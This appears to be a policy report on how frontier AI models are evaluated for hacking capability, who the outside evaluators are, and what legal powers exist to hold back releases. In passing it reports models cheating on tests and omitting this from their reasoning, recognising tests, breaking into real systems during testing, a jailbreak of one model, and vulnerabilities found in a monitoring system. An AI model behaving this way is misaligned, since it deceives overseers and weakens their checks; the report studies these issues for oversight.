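A model's test score depends partly on the tools and budget used in the test. If someone later builds better software for running the model, or tokens become cheaper, the same model will do better on the same test. It can cross a threshold months after release without any change to its weights. A developer that wrote "60% on this benchmark" into its policy would have to keep retesting models it had already released. It would also have to test each new version of a model, since a later version of Mythos Preview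 did better than the one AISI tested first.

Progress between models also shortens the time a threshold stays useful. Suppose a regulator had set a threshold in November 2025 at twice the best model's hacking time horizon. AISI's estimate at the time implied that new models would stay below it for eight months. Models then improved much faster, and a regulator that reviewed its thresholds once a year would have missed when they crossed the threshold.

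When a developer replaces a test that has become too easy with a harder one, old and new scores can't be compared directly, because 60% on the new test doesn't mean the same as 60% on the old one. The developer has to run some older models on the new test to find the score that matches the old threshold.

### Remedies and their limits

McFadyen and colleagues want testers to publish a curve showing how ability grows with computing time, instead of one score at one budget. Results at large budgets indicate what a well-funded group could achieve, and those at small budgets what almost anyone could. The researchers also want testers to compare old and new models over the same wide range of budgets, which would make weak tests easier to spot but would take a lot of computing time. If a curve is still rising at its end, it gives only a lower bound on ability, so a developer would still need a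 safety margin. Someone would also still have to choose the budget at which the threshold applies.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends using several kinds of evidence to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. It describes developers testing before they add safeguards, after they add them, and as close to release as possible, to catch late improvements. Combining different tests helps when their errors differ, but not much when every test uses the same weak tools, because they will then all be wrong in the same direction. The Forum admits that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough, which leaves a company plenty of room to reach the verdict it prefers.

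Even when there is a lot of evidence, most of it can also come from one source. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR (2026) ran only a few tests itself, with ten business days of access. The 212 scores are useful, but a few independent repeats could better reveal a mistake in how Anthropic ran its tests.

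AISI checks for cheating by reading transcripts by hand and searching them with an AI monitor. It can't rely on asking the models, which described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected its published results, but that pressure to test quickly could make these checks difficult. Large searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. It later found a fourth among transcripts the search had left out.

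For models that recognise tests, Apollo Research (2026) proposes giving outside testers access to the model's internal activity. The testers could look for unstated awareness of being tested, then change the activity directly (steering) to see whether the model behaves differently. This would address cheema's complaint because it measures the effect of awareness, not just its frequency. But steering could also disturb the abilities the testers want to measure, so a lower hacking score afterwards would be hard to interpret.

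Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun tracking the gap between tests and real use. This is a good check on ordinary behaviour, since customers generate plenty of examples every day, but a poor one on dangerous hacking ability, because the developer would discover what its test had missed only after a customer had used it.

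## Evaluation by outside parties

In third-party evaluation, someone other than the developer tests the model or reviews the developer's case for it. The evaluator may be a government body, a nonprofit or a company. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which had an interest in the result. An outside evaluator can do any of four jobs.

| Job | Question | What the evaluator needs | Example |
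|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring capability | How well can the model hack? | A version with reduced safeguards | AISI's simulated networks |
| Testing safeguards | How hard is the model to misuse? | The version customers will get | FAR.AI's estimates of jailbreak costs |
| Checking the reasoning | Does the evidence support the developer's conclusion? | Internal documents and interviews | METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports |
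| Deciding on release | Should the model go out? | Legal power, or a developer's promise to comply | The Commerce Department's directive of June 2026 |

Most evaluators do only the first two jobs and leave the developer to decide what to do about the results. Almost no outside party decides whether a model is released. The Commerce Department did in June, but it acted under export law and not as an evaluator.

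A reviewer can check a developer's reasoning without running new tests. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that covered automated AI research and found that the argument there did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that its own research had found well-calibrated answers to such surveys hard to get.

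Anthropic's next Risk Report was better received. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### The US and UK testing bodies

CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. According to the wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its UK counterpart.

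In May 2026 the centre reached similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the centre would test their models for cyber risks before release, and that officials from across the government could take part, including in classified settings. The centre has completed more than 40 evaluations. The companies take part voluntarily. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, said the centre needed to publish what it was testing for, "not just who it's testing with". NIST later took down its press release about the agreements.

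According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations and focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. CAISSI is also the industry's main contact in government, and has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by other countries. These duties give it reasons to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

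The centre has had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent head in November.

CAISSI's place in the government is also changing. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In June, Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The move would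 therefore put officials who request restrictions in charge of the people whose tests should show whether those restrictions are needed.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that critics fear officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of AISI, its British counterpart.

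The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. It still publishes guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft on measuring uplift. But outsiders can't learn from guidance how a particular model performed. The public knows about the centre's favourable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards mainly from Anthropic, the company it was testing.

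AISI has been more open, even about what went wrong in its own tests. But it is not a regulator, so a developer can release a model despite its findings.

### METR and the specialist firms

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free tokens from the companies. AISI is one of its funders. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of about $71 million, seven times what the US government gives CAISI in a year.

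Other evaluators specialise. Irregular tests models' hacking abilities, SecureBio works on biological risks, and Apollo Research has worked on models that recognise when they are being tested. In September, Anthropic added the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards.

### Access, time and freedom to publish

Suppose a model given 100 hacking tasks solves 20, fails 20 and refuses 60. Without its safeguards, it might have scored anywhere from 20% to 80%, a range too wide to compare with most thresholds. Measuring capability therefore requires a version that rarely refuses, while testing safeguards requires the finished product, with all the filters and account checks that customers will face.

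Checking a developer's reasoning requires access to the company as well as the model. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. All of this information came from Anthropic, so a reviewer could spot gaps more easily than falsehoods.

Giving testers only a short time with a model tends to make it look safer than it is, because hacking scores keep rising as testers spend more time and computing power. Staff from the research groups METR and Redwood Research had three weeks to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result, according to METR's *Updates*.

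Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even a correct evaluation finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes the model or the software around it. They want evaluators to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change.

An evaluator may be free to publish its conclusions but not the evidence for them. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic could require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

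Anthropic used that right within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell how much they have to take on trust.

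Redactions don't always remove important information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Some secrecy is hard to avoid when evaluating hacking ability, because attackers can use published exploits. An evaluator can still publish its success rates, how much time it had and which safeguards it switched off.

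### Effects on releases

Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5, which led to the Commerce Department's directive, is the clearest case of an outside party's result changing a release. But Amazon had no formal role in judging the release, and official and private testing before launch had not prevented the jailbreak. CAISI's later tests may have helped bring the model back, although the evaluation Lutnick cited concerned diversion risks.

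Outside testing also delayed GPT-5.6, but it is less clear that the results mattered, because OpenAI hasn't said whether CAISI's findings prompted the changes it made.

Private evaluators have had less visible influence. METR recommended changes to the experiments OpenAI used to judge the risk from its gpt-oss models, and later published details of OpenAI's response. This may have improved the evidence, but OpenAI still released the models. METR's criticism of the February Risk Report had no obvious effect on any release either.

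Developers that held models back that autumn mostly cited their own tests. OpenAI did so with GPT-6.1 Astra, and Amodei wrote in the essay CyberScoop quoted that "we found" the problem behind Anthropic's November delay. Outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic by then and may have contributed, but Amodei did not credit them with finding the problem.

These cases probably understate evaluators' influence, because a developer can fix a problem an evaluator finds before launch and never mention it. But that influence is weak partly because reviews come late. METR published its review of the February report in May and its verdict on the July models in November. A review published three or four months later can improve the next report, but it can't stop a release that has already happened.

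A developer could give outside results more weight by committing in advance to act on them. For example, it could promise to treat a model as over its cyber threshold if a named evaluator, with agreed access, could not rule that out. The developer would still choose the safeguards, but it would no longer decide alone whether the model needed them.

### Who chooses, who pays and who judges

Developers currently usually choose their own evaluators. Brundage and colleagues describe individually negotiated contracts, with terms the public rarely sees, that let a developer substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. An evaluator that expects to lose its next contract over a harsh report has a reason to soften the report. Anthropic's managers have given up part of this choice for Risk Reports, since the Long-Term Benefit Trust can approve the reviewers.

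Payment creates a similar problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but neither source existed yet. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but it doesn't clearly meet this standard.

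METR avoids the payment problem but has other conflicts of interest. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. That may be right, but the field is small, and strict rules about friendships would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. METR's criticism of the February report also suggests that it is willing to displease Anthropic.

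Government evaluators don't need a developer's money, but they can have conflicts of interest too. Under the executive order, the NSA's director helps set the classified threshold and makes the final decision on which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The director has to consult other officials, but they all work for the same administration. If the NSA sets the threshold too low or misreads a test, a developer that disagrees has no neutral expert to turn to.

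### Research centres as assessors

The Federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university-run laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers for money.

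The centres would assess the evaluation standards, and federal agencies would keep the final decision. This arrangement is modelled on FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services for government use. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

The Federation admits that another assessor would take time and money, but thinks the existing contracts make this manageable. Time may be the harder of the two to find, since the government has at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it. The proposal would also do more to make evaluation independent of developers than of the NSA, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres. A second technical opinion could still catch errors, especially if the centres could record disagreements and Congress could see them.

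### Graded levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a broader approach called frontier AI auditing. Auditors would use deep access to a developer's private information to verify its safety and security claims. They would examine the whole company as well as its models, including how it uses AI internally, protects model weights and makes decisions.

Four AI Assurance Levels have been proposed to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they take less for granted and examine more of the organisation. At the fourth level, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

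Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, because the necessary techniques and organisations don't exist.

The levels would make capability thresholds easier to interpret. A reader who saw "Below Critical, at level 1" would know that the verdict depended largely on the developer's own information. A government could also demand a higher level as a model approached the threshold, where a mistake would matter most.

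To stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want a nonprofit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might gain from more auditing, but they acknowledge that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, or that the industry could grow faster than its supply of competent auditors.

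In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and because companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The objection is weaker for hacking, where a tester can check whether an exploit works. But an auditor can do little to check a claim that a model's safeguards are "sufficient" unless the developer has said what would count as insufficient.

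### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic committed in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing access comparable to an employee's. By mid-October, six METR staff were working in its offices on company equipment. SecureBio and Accenture are also taking part. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about it, question the people who make them and report incidents, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Embedded evaluation could solve the timing problem, because evaluators don't have to wait for a finished model. It also suits dangers that arise before launch, such as the theft of weights or a model that breaks out of a test.

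Access alone doesn't make an evaluation good. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Anthropic concedes that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators, who work beside a company's staff every day, should see or how they should report it. These evaluators may also come to share the staff's assumptions and fail to question them.

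Outside evaluators also give thieves another target. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its keys in March and used up a large amount of its credit for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. Having evaluators work on Anthropic's own equipment should reduce this risk, but it also gives Anthropic more control over how they work.

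Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff for this and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The lack of independent authority is the more serious problem, since METR can hire more people but can't give itself the legal backing of a bank supervisor. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing a warning, which may be enough while the company wants to look responsible, but it can't make Anthropic hold back a model. Amodei has suggested giving CAISSI that power by law, though the centre would first need a permanent director and a much larger budget.

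## The legal power to hold back a model

No US statute explicitly authorizes officials to block a model's release because it is too good at hacking. When the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, it relied on export law, which Congress wrote to control what companies send abroad. The European Union's law for AI models lets the European Commission restrict or recall them. California and New York require disclosure but can't block a release. Members of Congress have proposed giving a cabinet secretary that power.

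### Export law and remote users

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that takes effect immediately and requires one company to get a licence for a certain kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

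The letter covered people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national on US soil has exported it to that person's home country. A German engineer working in San Francisco on a visa counts as a foreign national, but the same engineer with permanent residency does not.

In practice the letter cut off US citizens too, because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. Checking nationality at login would not have solved this. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that businesses build models into their own software, so a foreign employee may use one without signing in to it. Another law firm, HSF Kramer (2026), reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it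 may collect users' citizenship and nationality. A similar future order might therefore leave some US users connected.

Lawyers' main doubt is whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law does not already cover it.

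The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this to reverse engineering. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. The essay argues that if the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answers one either. The argument is good, but Anthropic has weakened it by repeatedly warning that foreign laboratories do distil its models.

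Rozenshtein describes another theory, in which export rules apply to the model's output. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools, so a working exploit might qualify as technology. This theory fits the worry about cyber capability better than the others do, but it would make a ban on all foreign access depend on showing that Anthropic's filters were inadequate. If the filters reliably stopped Fable 5 from giving exploits to foreigners, there would be little to control. The Harvard essay also objects that the letter named the two models rather than a particular kind of output.

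The letter had other weaknesses. One regulation it cited covers military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter barred nearly every foreign national. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. Sanctions law may not be a better basis. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but it exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

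Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights. A Biden-era rule put the weights of some advanced models on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models had not been subject to such restrictions. Export law is therefore a poor tool for hosted models, whose weights stay in the country, and for open models, whose weights are already available worldwide.

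The government's position has some merit. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use technology the rules exist for, and that officials who fear a leak should stop it first and argue about the technical details later. Legion, a legal technology company with Canadian staff, challenged the directive in court on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on whether remote access is an export.

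Even if the department has the authority, export law sets no threshold for how capable a model must be before officials can use that authority. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two approaches. Officials could control a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other available tools don't, or they could control any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defence in June, that weaker models could find the same flaws, works only under the first approach. Hoefer thinks agencies will drift towards the second because testing one model is easier than keeping track of every tool in the world. That would lead to far more restrictions, since nearly every frontier model can do something sensitive.

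### Licensing and free speech

Trump's June order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, and he probably could not have set up a general licensing system by executive order anyway. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that courts would quickly block a permit system that had no plausible basis in a statute. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) also concludes that Congress would have to pass a law, based on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance.

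Congress would then have to respect the First Amendment's protection of free speech. EFF, a digital-rights group, fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and helped establish that code can be protected speech. It argues that controls on AI models raise the same concerns, although it accepts that real cyber risks may justify limited rules.

The best-known of those cases involved an academic named Bernstein, who objected to needing a licence to publish an encryption program. The courts agreed with him, but the decision isn't binding precedent. Mark and Scher read the decision narrowly, as protecting the program because Bernstein was using it to communicate ideas to other researchers. They think the First Amendment would similarly protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not weights, which are machine instructions that no human can read.

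Mark and Scher think free-speech law protects what people write with a model's help, as an extension of their own speech. A user may therefore have a stronger free-speech objection to a shutdown than the developer. But they expect courts to uphold a licensing system for models if it has fair procedures. They are more doubtful about classifying AI research, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

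The First Amendment also limits why the government may act. A federal court temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the judge considered the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power. If a developer could show that officials had restricted its model to punish it for its opinions, the restriction would be vulnerable to challenge even if a valid statute authorized it.

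### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes once the model's training compute passes the legal threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. The Act classifies models by their general ability relative to other models, so it doesn't specify a level of hacking skill that would trigger the rules.

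A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will, which can be well before training ends. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

The Act's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, explains how a developer should decide whether to release a model. The developer sets criteria for how much systemic risk it will accept, including a safety margin, and then assesses the model against them. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to add safeguards and reassess, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. It must also report its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The office doesn't have to approve the report first, so the company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, though the Commission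 can challenge that decision later.

Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. If the company refuses, the Commission can enforce the request with a fine of up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

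The Act scheduled these enforcement powers to begin on 2 August 2026. Amendments that came into force six days earlier postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), but the Act regulates those systems separately from general-purpose models.

Article 93 doesn't require the Commission to wait for an attack, so the Commission could in principle recall a model because of its capabilities. A company with strong safeguards would surely reply that a recall wasn't necessary. The Act therefore allows a restriction based on capability, but capability alone isn't enough to justify one. The Act also has no effect on what the company offers in other countries.

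### California and New York

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, finds that the EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law. The states also give their officials much less power over releases than the EU does.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on the risks of each new frontier model when they release it. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger.

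California can't stop a release under this law, but it can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including violations of the developer's own framework. A company that promised not to release a model above some threshold would therefore risk a fine if it released one. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, and the fine is tiny compared with what a company earns from a leading model.

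New York's RAISE Act came closer to a release ban. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. As amended, it doesn't let the state block a release either. It takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

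### The bills in Congress

Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 would give the federal government the power to stop a model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) after working with Democrat Lori Trahan on an earlier draft. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
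|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident has already happened outside testing |
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary, through the director of CISA |
| What the order can do | Suspend or restrict development, internal use or release | Suspend accounts, end access or shut the system down |
| Appeal | A hearing at the Commerce Department, then the courts once the order is final | A petition to the department within 48 hours, or a federal appeals court within 60 days |
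| Highest daily fine | $10 million | $20 million |

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model could do so, for example, by helping with a cyber weapon that isn't publicly available. An order can depend on whether particular safeguards are in place, and must describe any fix that would remove the danger, but the Secretary can issue one even if no fix exists. The bill could therefore support restricting a model that no safeguard could make safe enough, if the danger was imminent.

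The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A developer that asks for a hearing within 10 days must get a decision within 30 days of asking, and the department has to justify the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. This is an improvement on the June letter, which gave Anthropic no explanation of the danger and no end date for the controls.

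However, courts could not review a provisional order until it became final, except on constitutional grounds. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under this bill they might have ended before a judge could consider whether they were justified.

The bill would also make its procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) presents this as covering every federal actor. But the provision applies only to actions taken substantially because of such a risk, so the Commerce Department could again say that its concern was foreign military intelligence and argue that export law still applied.

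The AI Kill Switch Act has a much narrower trigger. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding an ability from its monitors, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. Officials couldn't act just because tests showed that a model was dangerous. The bill also leaves out incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. The bill is useful for a model already out of control, but it wouldn't work as a capability threshold.

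In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing by the Energy Department. Their bill would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and fine developers at least $1 million a day for not complying, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). They were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

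Other senators were negotiating a separate bill that month. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that it might let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Semafor also described a bill that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", so it might not cover hacking.

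### Whether to license

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, opposes what he calls a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argues that models would wait in long queues for approval while Chinese developers faced no such delay (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). He also accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of regulatory capture, saying that Anthropic wants rules so strict that only a company like Anthropic could follow them.

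Amodei replied that the effect on competition depends on the details of the rules. He said many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most advanced models. The journalist Jeremy Kahn added that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. His comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is limited because opening a restaurant doesn't take billions of dollars.

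Sacks's worry about queues is a strong objection to requiring approval for every frontier model, but a much weaker one to an emergency power like the FRONTIER Act's, because developers could release their models without waiting and most would never receive an order. The bill also reserves its most expensive duty, continuous assessment by a licensed outside body, for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

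An emergency power may be used too late. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, warns that orders issued after a release won't always work, particularly for open-weight models. The case for prior approval is therefore strongest for those models.

Supporters of voluntary review can argue that it is faster than going through a court or setting up a new agency. HSF Kramer thinks Anthropic's cooperation with officials may have served it better than a lawsuit would have. Mark and Scher, who favour licensing, concede that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. But a voluntary system has no clear way to resolve disagreements between the government and a developer. The Brennan Center asks what happens if the government's 30 days run out before it has finished testing, or if it still objects. The developer could legally go ahead, but since June it would have to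 consider whether an export order might follow. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the June export directive as the preclearance regime that the executive order had disclaimed, with even less process.

Voluntary review also raises the competition problem. Just Security's article on the order argues that it entrenches the leading companies, so people who oppose licensing because they fear it would protect the biggest companies should be wary of the present arrangement too.

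Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate in September for binding government standards that require independent audits and don't override stronger state laws. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overturn the decision.

Amodei took a similar position in an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, published shortly before the Fable directive. He argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, but he also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He later proposed letting a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted. This would put the decision closer to the people who run the tests, but that helps only if the centre is independent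 of the White House.

The FRONTIER Act would leave the decision with the Commerce Secretary, the official who signed the June letter. The Secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but could ignore the advice. Written findings and expiry dates would make favouritism easier to spot, but they wouldn't prevent a Secretary from acting against one company and leaving an equally dangerous rival alone. A published capability threshold would make that harder, because the rival could be tested against the same standard. The bill doesn't require a threshold, and the Secretary must apply published assessment methods only if the department has published any. A provisional order can go ahead without them.

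## What a restricted release gains and costs

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that chosen partners could use it to find and fix software flaws before criminals or hostile states had an equally capable model. How much this achieved depends on how long the defenders' advantage lasted and how many flaws they fixed in that time.

### Forms of restriction

| Form | Example from 2026 | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
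|---|---|---|---|
| Full withholding | GPT-6.1 Astra | All use by customers | Theft of the weights, accidents inside the company |
| Partner-only access | Claude Mythos Preview | Use by anyone the developer hasn't chosen | Misuse by a partner's employee or through a stolen account |
| Verified users | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Anonymous use | False applications, stolen accounts |
| Public version with some functions blocked | Claude Fable 5 | Easy access to those functions | Jailbreaks |
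| Fixed delay | Anthropic's six weeks from 30 November | Misuse before the release date | Misuse after it |

Withholding a model entirely keeps it from defenders as well as attackers, so defenders get more time to prepare but can't use the model to do so. Delaying a release has the same effect unless someone outside the company gets early access.

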